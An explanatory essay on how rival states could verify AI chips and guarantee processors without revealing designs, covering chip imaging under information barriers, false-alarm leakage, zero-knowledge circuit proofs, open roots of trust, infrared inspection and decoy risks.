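*Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) describes several weaknesses that a panel at Sandia found in the 2014 proposal. The protocol shows that items are identical, but they could all be empty containers unless the inspectors have another reason to trust the reference. Any mismatch also reveals part of the secret preload. A slightly misplaced warhead would leave visible edges in the result, and errors too small to notice in one inspection could add up to a picture over many. The panel suggested pooling the detectors' bubbles before counting them, so that the result would contain no picture.

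A chip lab would find this method hard to copy because there is no obvious way to preload an electron microscope with the negative of a chip. The lab would have to record the images and then protect them. TRIS could discard most of its measurement because 17 numbers were enough to recognise a type of warhead. But an implant in a chip may show up only in the finest detail, so an information barrier for chip images has to hold nearly the whole design.

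### A procedure for chips

The procedure below adapts these ideas to chips. As a whole it is a proposal, though researchers have demonstrated some of the steps separately.

1. The designer divides the layout file into small square tiles and commits itself to their contents by giving the inspecting party a hash. If the designer builds the hash as a Merkle tree, which combines the tiles' hashes in pairs until only one remains, it can later reveal a single tile and prove that the tile belongs to the committed layout. This is routine for ordinary files, but a proposal for inspecting chips.
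2. The inspectors choose chips at random from working data centres. They do this after the designer has committed to the layout, so that the designer can't adjust the file to suit the chips. Random selection is common in treaty inspections, but a proposal here.
3. Technicians delayer and photograph the chips in a room that both sides control and that has no outside connection. Researchers have demonstrated the imaging on small, older chips. The jointly controlled room is a proposal.
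4. A computer lines up the images with the layout and scores how much each tile differs. Puschner and colleagues demonstrated a similar comparison on the transistor layer of four chips. Comparing every layer of an AI chip is a proposal.
5. The barrier releases an agreed result, such as pass or fail. TRIS and the British-Norwegian machine demonstrated this for radiation. For chip images it is a proposal.
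6. The two sides investigate any suspect tiles under rules they agreed in advance. This is a proposal.
7. Technicians destroy the images, or seal them under both sides' control in case of a later dispute. Destroying a storage drive is easy, but nobody can prove afterwards that no copy exists. The room has to prevent copying in the first place, and its ability to do so is untested.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* suggests the same order for checking what AI chips have computed. The data centre first hands over hashes of its records. The inspectors then pick a random sample for analysis in a sealed environment, so the data centre can't tell in advance which records it will have to produce.

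### What an alarm reveals

The leak from this procedure depends mainly on how often the computer raises a false alarm. Consider a die of 800 square millimetres, about the size of Nvidia's H200, and a microscope that records one pixel for every 5 nanometres:

800 mm² ÷ (5 nm)² = 3.2 × 10¹³ pixels per layer

At one byte per pixel, each layer takes 32 terabytes. If the designer divides the layout into square tiles 10 micrometres wide, there are 8 million of them. Each tile contains 4 million pixels and, at the H200's average density, about 10,000 transistors.

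A pass or fail result reveals one bit of information. Naming one suspect tile out of 8,000,000 reveals about 23 bits (log₂ 8,000,000), which give only the tile's position. The serious leak comes when somebody looks at the tile to find out what is wrong with it.

If the computer wrongly flagged one tile in a million, there would be about eight false alarms per layer. Analysts from the inspecting party who looked at all eight would see a millionth of the layer. Tiles flagged on different layers would rarely lie above one another, so the analysts would struggle to follow a wire from one layer to the next.

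However, AI chips contain many copies of the same circuits. The H200's die has 144 copies of its main computing block, so analysts could combine tiles from different copies into a picture of one block. If these copies filled half the die, and the laboratory imaged 1,000 chips and opened the tile behind every false alarm, the analysts would see 0.1 per cent of the tiles on each layer but about 13 per cent of that layer in the repeated block.

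False alarms in real experiments have been much more common. Puschner and colleagues had 360 in less than a square millimetre of their 28 nm chip, or about one for every 27 tiles of this size. Their best chip had about one for every 3,000. At the 28 nm chip's rate, an 800-square-millimetre die would produce about 300,000 false alarms per layer. If these fell at random, opening all the flagged tiles from a single chip would reveal more than 99 per cent of that layer of the repeated block.

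The laboratory could reduce false alarms by requiring a larger difference before it flags a tile, but it would then miss smaller implants. The table shows this trade-off for differences measured in standard deviations, assuming that the scores of unaltered tiles follow a bell curve.

| False alarm rate | Alarms per layer | Difference that triggers an alarm | Difference caught 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
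| 1 in 1,000 tiles | 8,000 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.008 | 6.0 | 7.3 |

Cutting the alarms from 8,000 to eight would let an implant stand out about 40 per cent more before the laboratory reliably caught it. That trade-off seems good for both sides. But dust, scratches and polishing damage cause large differences far more often than a bell curve predicts, so a real laboratory would get more alarms than the table shows. Better cleaning might therefore do more to protect the design than better encryption.

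The two sides can also resolve many alarms without showing anyone a picture. The laboratory could clean loose dust off the tile and scan it again before removing the next layer. If the alarm persists, the computer could check the same tile on another chip, as in the dispute test described earlier. A repeated alarm points to a fault in the comparison software or a real departure from the layout, so somebody has to look at the tile. They need to do this only once, because the explanation will cover every other chip of that model.

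If only one chip triggers the alarm, an analyst from a third country could examine the tile and choose from a short list of agreed findings, such as "polishing damage" or "extra circuit".

Cankaya describes a similar problem in checking AI computation, where a mismatch doesn't show whether someone cheated or a component failed. The agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every error as a violation, but it will deter nobody if they accept every excuse. Cankaya recommends agreeing on increasing levels of disclosure that end in a finding of error or malice. For chips, the agreement should also limit how many tiles the inspecting party may open, because that party could otherwise alter the software to flag the circuits it most wants to see.

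### Trusting the comparison computer

The comparison computer handles every image, so the designer worries that it will leak them, while the inspecting party worries that it will miss an implant. One side or the other also had to supply the computer's own chips, which ra ises the same problem of trust as the chips being inspected.

TRIS is small enough to check fairly thoroughly, since its application programs fit on one-megabyte memory chips. A computer that compares terabytes of images needs far more software and storage. Checking the hash of its software would give less assurance, because a tampered computer could keep a clean copy to produce the right hash while running something else.

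Cankaya assumes that neither side can ever trust a processor made abroad, even after inspecting it, and avoids needing a processor that both sides trust. In a chip lab, each side could bring its own computer, and both computers would compare the same images with the same layout. The inspecting party would rely on its own computer to find implants, and the designer's secrets would be protected by the sealed room, which stops that computer from sending anything out, and by destroying its storage afterwards.

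The inspecting party's computer still has to report its answer. One way to limit the report to a single bit is to give the computer two long random codewords beforehand, one for pass and one for fail. The designer receives the hash of each codeword but not the codewords. When the comparison ends, the computer outputs one codeword, and the designer checks it against the hashes before letting it out of the room. The designer can't forge a pass without knowing the pass codeword, and the computer can't add anything to the message. The designer should release the answer at a fixed time, so that the length of the calculation doesn't reveal anything.

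Both computers would be fooled if someone tampered with the microscope they share. In *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (2020), inspectors make the neutron detectors themselves and record each one's unique optical pattern so that the host can't substitute another. The host may take apart a random few to make sure they are harmless. Microscopes are too expensive to treat this way, but the method might work for their image sensors.

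The inspectors could also test the whole system with a small chip of their own that contains a change only they know about. The Sandia panel wanted inspectors to bring a false item to warhead inspections for the same reason, but worried that a mismatch would reveal the secret preload. With chips, the computers would compare the test chip with its own layout, so a mismatch would reveal nothing about the designer's product.

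### What a match proves

Delegates at a 2011 workshop on the British-Norwegian project discussed the "initialization problem" of confirming that an item entering an inspection system is what its owner claims. A chip's layout poses the same problem because the side under suspicion supplies it, and matching the chip's images to the layout cannot expose a backdoor that the layout already contains. The information barrier makes such a backdoor slightly harder to detect, because no engineer sees the images and could notice something odd.

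Someone therefore still has to review the design, or at least the part the agreement relies on, and the commitment makes a partial review more useful. The signature-checking block described earlier would fill roughly four tiles. The designer could reveal those tiles and use the Merkle tree to prove, with 23 hashes per tile, that they belong to the committed layout. Reviewers could then compare them with the netlist they had examined. The barrier would check that the rest of the chip matched its declared layout, but it would not detect a backdoor that was already in that layout.

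In principle, the inspecting party could put software in the room that searches the hidden part for suspicious circuits and releases only a count. But two rivals would find it much harder to agree on what makes a circuit suspicious than on whether an image matches a drawing, and the search would probably raise many more alarms than the matching would.

Normal manufacturing variation also limits what a match can prove. A foundry prints wires with rounded corners and slightly uneven widths, so a computer that required perfect copies would reject every chip. Like TRIS, the computer needs an allowance for ordinary differences. An attacker who knows the allowance can try to stay within it, for example by thinning a wire slightly so that it fails early. Look-alike cells would pass under any allowance that accepts genuine chips.

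The laboratory has to measure ordinary variation on real chips, and should do so inside the sealed room to protect the foundry's secrets. If these sample chips also contain an implant, a computer that used only them as its reference would accept the implant as normal. Comparing chips with the layout, and using the sample chips only to set how much deviation to allow, reduces that risk.

### Proofs about secret circuits

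Cryptography offers a way to check a design file without showing it to anyone. This research began because companies that sell design blocks don't want to hand them over before being paid, while customers want to check that the blocks work before paying.

*Pythia* (Mouris and Tsoutsos, 2020) lets the customer choose test inputs for a secret netlist. The seller runs the tests and supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the answers came from the netlist. A keyed fingerprint of the netlist shows that the seller used the same netlist for every test.

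The proofs need a great deal of computing. Mouris and Tsoutsos used a server with 96 virtual processor cores and 748 gigabytes of memory, and found it impractical to prove more than 650 gates at a time. They split each circuit into pieces of only nine gates so they could prove many pieces at once. The signature-checking block has about 9,000 gates, so a single test input would require about 1,000 of these pieces, and more if the circuit took several clock cycles to produce an answer. An AI chip with 10 billion gates would require over a billion pieces.

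Like other tests, Pythia can miss an implant with a rare trigger. In *zk-Sherlock* (2022), Mouris, Gouert and Tsoutsos look for such triggers by proving which gates never switch during the tests. In eight clean circuits, 32 sets of random inputs were enough to make every gate switch. The method caught the implants they added to five small circuits. They estimated that it would miss an implant about 6 per cent of the time in one of the smallest circuits and about 1.5 per cent in another, because the test inputs might set off the trigger and make it look like an ordinary gate.

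Those results may not hold for an AI chip. A large chip has many legitimate circuits that handle rare errors, which would look as suspicious as a trigger. An attacker who knew the method could also build a trigger from gates that switch often.

*Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (Shen, Huang and Jin, 2026) describes a way to compare a secret circuit with a public specification on every possible input instead of a sample. The method combines the two, feeds them the same inputs, and adds gates that output 1 if their answers differ. The designer then proves that this output can never be 1. Earlier zero-knowledge methods for such proofs required a public formula, and just hiding the formula would have let a dishonest designer prove something about a different circuit. The new method separates the secret part of the formula from the public part and checks that they fit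 together.

The inspector learns roughly how many gates the circuit has and how long the proof is. Shen and colleagues also found a shortcut that made proving up to 2.88 times as fast but revealed slightly more. Their practical examples include the S-box of the AES cipher, a small circuit that replaces one eight-bit number with another. It has only 256 possible inputs, so an inspector could test them all. The method covers only circuits without memory, which excludes much of what an AI chip does, and it cannot detect an implant that gives correct answers while leaking data through its power use.

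The public specification might also reveal valuable information about the computing core of an AI chip. For a standard cipher it would reveal little, because what the cipher does is already public and only the efficient circuit is secret. Proofs of this kind therefore suit a root of trust much better than a computing core.

All of these methods check a file, so inspectors would still need images to show that the proof applies to the physical chip. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023) applies a form of encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. In a chip lab, this could keep the images encrypted on the comparison computer, but the microscope would still produce them unencrypted, so it would still need a sealed room around it.

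Secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data, may be more useful for chips already on sale. *MPℓ◦C* (Mouris, Gouert and Tsoutsos, 2023) combines it with logic locking to check secret designs. A rival that can buy a chip could photograph it in its own laboratory, while the designer kept the layout file private. Both sides could then use a joint calculation to check whether the images matched the file. The rival would not see the exact layout, and would have only images it could have made anyway.

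Such a comparison would require a secure calculation over trillions of pixels, far beyond the circuits in these experiments. The rival could also misuse the results by correcting its reconstruction of the chip a little at a time and requesting a new comparison after each change, gradually turning an error-filled copy of the layout into an accurate one. The agreement would therefore have to limit the number of comparisons for each design, and the designer would want each one to return a single answer for the whole chip.

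## Components designed to be inspected

A neutral lab and an information barrier are both meant to protect a design that is worth stealing. The two sides could avoid much of that work by inspecting and relying on a small component that contains few secrets, and leaving the AI chip uninspected.

### The guarantee processor

Aarne and Petrie propose a guarantee processor that would monitor an AI chip, check its work against agreed rules and sign a certificate if the work complies. The data would never have to leave the machine. An enclosure around the hardware would either show signs of tampering or disable the AI chip if someone broke in.

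*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) argues that a designer could publish everything about this processor without revealing trade secrets, because it can be smaller and simpler than an AI chip and depends less on speed. Anyone could then review the code, and laboratories could compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen processors. Publication would also remove most of the export control problem.

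The data available to the guarantee processor limits what it can prove. Power readings show roughly how hard an AI chip is working, but they are a poor guide to what it is computing. A device plugged into a spare slot could read the AI chip's memory, though Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might fake those readings. They prefer an "interlock", in which all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor or a buffer that the processor can read. The network card is a promising place for the interlock because data-centre operators can already replace the card with one from another manufacturer.

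An interlock does not require anyone to trust the inside of the AI chip, but this means the interlock's own processor has to be fairly powerful. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing blocks in an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which takes far more computing power than an ordinary security chip has.

### What stays closed in an open chip

OpenTitan, the most mature open design, is a root of trust that comes as a separate chip or as a block inside a larger one. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton makes the separate chip. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that the chip was on sale in Chromebooks, after seven years of work by more than 275 contributors.

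Caliptra is an open root of trust that exists only as a block for larger data-centre chips, including AI chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025).

In both cases the open part is mainly the RTL and the firmware. A manufacturer still needs analogue blocks and the foundry's cells, memories and power circuits. *OpenTitan*, by lowRISC, the non-profit company that maintains the project, describes these as the property of chip makers and foundries. The Caliptra specification likewise leaves foundry components, analogue blocks and physical layout to whoever builds the chip. A member of the public who photographed an OpenTitan chip would therefore have the code but no official layout to compare with the pictures.

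The closed parts matter for security. In OpenTitan, one analogue block supplies clocks, power, raw random numbers and the sensors that detect physical attacks. According to OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification*, Nuvoton controls most of that block's defences. If someone secretly made the random numbers predictable, an attacker could guess the keys, and reviewers would find nothing wrong in the published code. An agreement between rivals would have to require either opening this block too or mixing random numbers from several independent sources.

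Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware engineer in Singapore, helped produce another partly open security chip, the Baochip-1x. Huang added open processor cores to unused space on a 22 nm chip that the company Crossbar was already designing. *Baochip-1x*, a post on Huang's blog bunniestudios, lists the parts that remain closed: the bus that carries data around the chip, the USB connection, a clock circuit, the voltage regulators and the input and output pads. Huang compares them to wires, because data should pass through them unchanged, but accepts that they could hide a backdoor. The bus is the most worrying, because a circuit there could copy a key as it passes.

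A reader looked through the open code and argued, in a comment under the post, that one of Crossbar's encryption circuits used an outdated defence against power measurements. Huang, who had not designed that circuit, thought the criticism could well be right. A rival's reviewers would want to find this kind of flaw, and the reader was able to raise it without a treaty.

Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes how a German laboratory attacked production OpenTitan chips with lasers and measured their emissions to see whether they would leak keys or skip security checks. The work led to several improvements, but it tested resistance to outside attackers and did not look for implants.

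### Looking through the back of a chip

Huang has also developed a cheap way to look inside a chip without destroying it or removing it from its circuit board. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths just above 1,000 nm, which an ordinary camera sensor can still faintly detect. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), Huang removed the infrared filter from a digital camera and shone 1,070 nm light through the back of a chip. The camera recorded the pattern of light reflected off the lowest metal layers. The method works only on packages that leave the back of the silicon exposed, as many modern packages do.

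The sharpest of these pictures had pixels about 1.1 micrometres wide, close to the limit for that light. A typical logic gate in a 28 nm chip is 0.8 micrometres tall, so an inspector can count memories, converters and connection pads, and see how densely the logic is packed, but cannot make out single gates. Changes to the impurities in a transistor do not show. At the average density of Nvidia's H200, one pixel of that size would cover about 130 transistors.

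In May 2026 Huang examined how much memory an attacker could hide from a sharper infrared microscope and use to store malicious code or a stolen key. According to bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust*, an extra block of memory in the 22 nm Baochip would be obvious, and so would extra columns in an existing block. An extra row is harder to detect, and Huang calls detection "a coin toss" if the attacker works inside the foundry and can customise the memory. Inspection reduces the amount an attacker could hide from several kilobytes to perhaps a few dozen bytes, which is too little for much code but enough for an encryption key.

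To catch smaller changes, Huang would combine the infrared pictures with self-tests built into the chip. An implant could include circuitry that fakes the correct answers, so the test should be complicated enough that any such circuitry would show up in infrared. Huang roughly calculates that the test for a 28 nm chip would need only a few extra bits of stored information. An attacker might still scatter the circuitry so that no single spot looked different. Huang demonstrated the camera on ordinary commercial chips but did not measure how many planted implants it would find.

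With infrared photography, inspectors could check every device, which is its main advantage over an electron microscope. A random sample may contain no altered devices, whereas photographs of every device would miss only alterations too small to see. Inspectors could use both methods by photographing all the guarantee processors in infrared and delayering a few to examine under an electron microscope.

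The enclosure that protects a guarantee processor from tampering would also block the camera. Inspectors would have to photograph the processor before someone sealed it in, and then rely on the seal. Huang's method is meant to avoid this gap between checking a chip and using it.

### Older manufacturing processes

A security component can be made with an older process than an AI chip, which makes it easier to inspect. Larger features can be imaged with fewer pixels, and older chips usually have fewer layers to remove. In the experiment by Puschner and colleagues, the 90 and 65 nm chips took 12 to 16 hours per square millimetre to image, and the 40 and 28 nm chips took 38 to 50 hours.

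The foundry also has less to lose if the component is made with an old process. SMIC already makes 7 nm chips, so it would learn little from a cross-section of a 28 nm chip made by TSMC. 28 nm manufacturing is also too old to be on Taiwan's list of protected technologies. But an old process doesn't protect the designer, whose architectural ideas are just as readable at 28 nm, so the component needs an open design as well.

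Harack and colleagues reason that a chip simple enough to check after manufacture will probably be slower, because each generation of chips has been more complex and faster than the last. They expect the slowdown to be worst for AI chips and the network hardware that connects them, but give no figure. As a rough comparison, Google's first AI chip, made at 28 nm and in use by 2015, performed about 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, while an H200 performs about 2,000 trillion. Better architecture, a larger die and much more electricity explain part of that twentyfold gap.

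Nobody would accept such a loss in the AI chip itself, but it might be acceptable in the guarantee processor. One 192nd of a Blackwell chip's 8-bit speed is about 23 trillion operations per second, a quarter of the speed of Google's old chip. This comparison shows only that the job is plausible at 28 nm, because training mostly uses floating-point numbers, which need larger circuits.

An interlock in the network card would have to process data faster. Petrie and Aarne mention a current Nvidia card that handles 800 gigabits per second. To match that, a chip running at 350 megahertz, like the Baochip's main processor, would have to handle nearly 2,300 bits per clock cycle. Many circuits working in parallel could do that, but each one would add to the area that inspectors have to check.

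### The decoy problem

Building an open block into the AI chip avoids a separate device but brings back the danger of a decoy, which Baker and colleagues raised. The Caliptra block shows how a decoy could work. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the surrounding chip must measure the code it starts and pass the results to Caliptra, which stores and signs them. A dishonest designer could build a chip that reports approved code and then runs something else. Caliptra would then sign a false report, even though the block matched its published design and the signature was genuine.

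Inspectors would therefore have to look beyond the block. Images of a narrow strip of the chip could confirm that the declared wires run from the root of trust to the processor that loads the code. Showing that no other route exists is much harder. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia AI chip contains 10 to 40 small control processors, and that at least one of them can reach everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. Inspectors would need to know that none of these processors can start code without reporting it.

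An inspection that begins with a few thousand gates could expand to most of the chip's control logic. The designer could still hide the arithmetic units but would have to reveal how the chip manages memory and starts work.

### A separate device or a pair

A separate guarantee processor moves the boundary from the inside of the AI chip to the circuit board, where inspectors can see and test the connections without learning how the AI chip works. They still have to check that every connection goes through the processor. A spare network port or a hidden transmitter would make the processor a decoy too, and Harack and colleagues point out that transmitters keep getting smaller and easier to hide.

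The separation also makes tampering easier. Signals inside a chip are hard to alter, but an attacker can reach those on a board, or unplug the processor and replace it. Someone could also divert AI chips before a guarantee processor is attached. The enclosure is therefore essential, but Aarne and Petrie consider physical protection a less mature science than cryptography. Petrie and Aarne found four commercial security devices with the highest American rating for physical protection. No one has publicly broken them, but it is unclear whether they would withstand an attack by a state, and an enclosure for AI chips would also have to let out far more heat than these devices do.

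Rivals who can't agree on one processor could each supply their own. In the version Aarne and Petrie outline, everything passes through two processors built to the same specification by opposing blocs, and the machine locks if their outputs differ. Neither side has to inspect the other's processor for circuits that would falsify a result, and other countries can trust the pair unless the two blocs collude. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the second processor might raise the extra cost from 5 per cent of the AI chip's price to 10 per cent, though these figures are only illustrative.

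Pairing requires both sides to trust the part that compares the outputs, so that part needs an enclosure they both accept, perhaps one side's enclosure inside the other's. Either side could also shut down the other's data centre by making its own processor disagree. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors and accepting the majority output, but the third processor's manufacturer would have to be independent of both blocs. Comparing outputs also would not stop a processor from leaking data by radio or through its power use.

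Another option is to run the checks on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the owner configures after purchase. The regular structure of FPGAs may make alterations easier to spot. The owner can also lay out the same function in many ways, so a foundry would not know where to put a useful implant.

A separate device clearly protects AI chip designs better than a block inside the chip does. It does not find implants in the AI chip, but it makes some of them irrelevant because the inspecting party no longer relies on the chip's reports about itself. That may be enough to verify a treaty, but it would not have settled the H20 dispute, because a guarantee processor cannot stop an implant that disables the chip on a set date.

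### What exists in late 2026

The open security chips are real products, but most of the arrangements that rivals would need have only been proposed. There is little evidence on Caliptra's use, though the consultancy ABI Research reports that cloud companies are increasingly adopting it. The Baochip is still a small venture. Its $9.50 test board reached its funding goal in March 2026, according to Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x*. CNX Software's *Dabao board features open-source hardware Baochip-1x RISC-V MCU (Crowdfunding)* (2026) gave the end of June as the date for first deliveries.

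| Design | Status | Main limit for rivals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan as a separate chip | Product, in Chromebooks since March 2026; Google planned to use it in data centres later in the year | Closed analogue and foundry parts, and not sold on the open market |
| OpenTitan inside a larger chip | Built into a server processor by the chip company Rivos | The rest of the processor is closed |
| Caliptra | Published design that chip makers can use | Could be a decoy |
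| Baochip-1x | Product in small numbers | Closed bus and analogue parts |
| Infrared inspection | Working method | Cannot see single gates |
| Guarantee processor | One prototype that measures power, as of April 2025 | The interlock is only a proposal |
| Paired processors | Proposal | No detailed design for comparing outputs |

Petrie and Aarne wanted guarantee processors ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that processors built into new AI chips would displace older hardware 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. If a manufacturer started now, that would happen between 2030 and 2034. Adding separate devices to existing machines would be quicker, which is another reason to prefer them.
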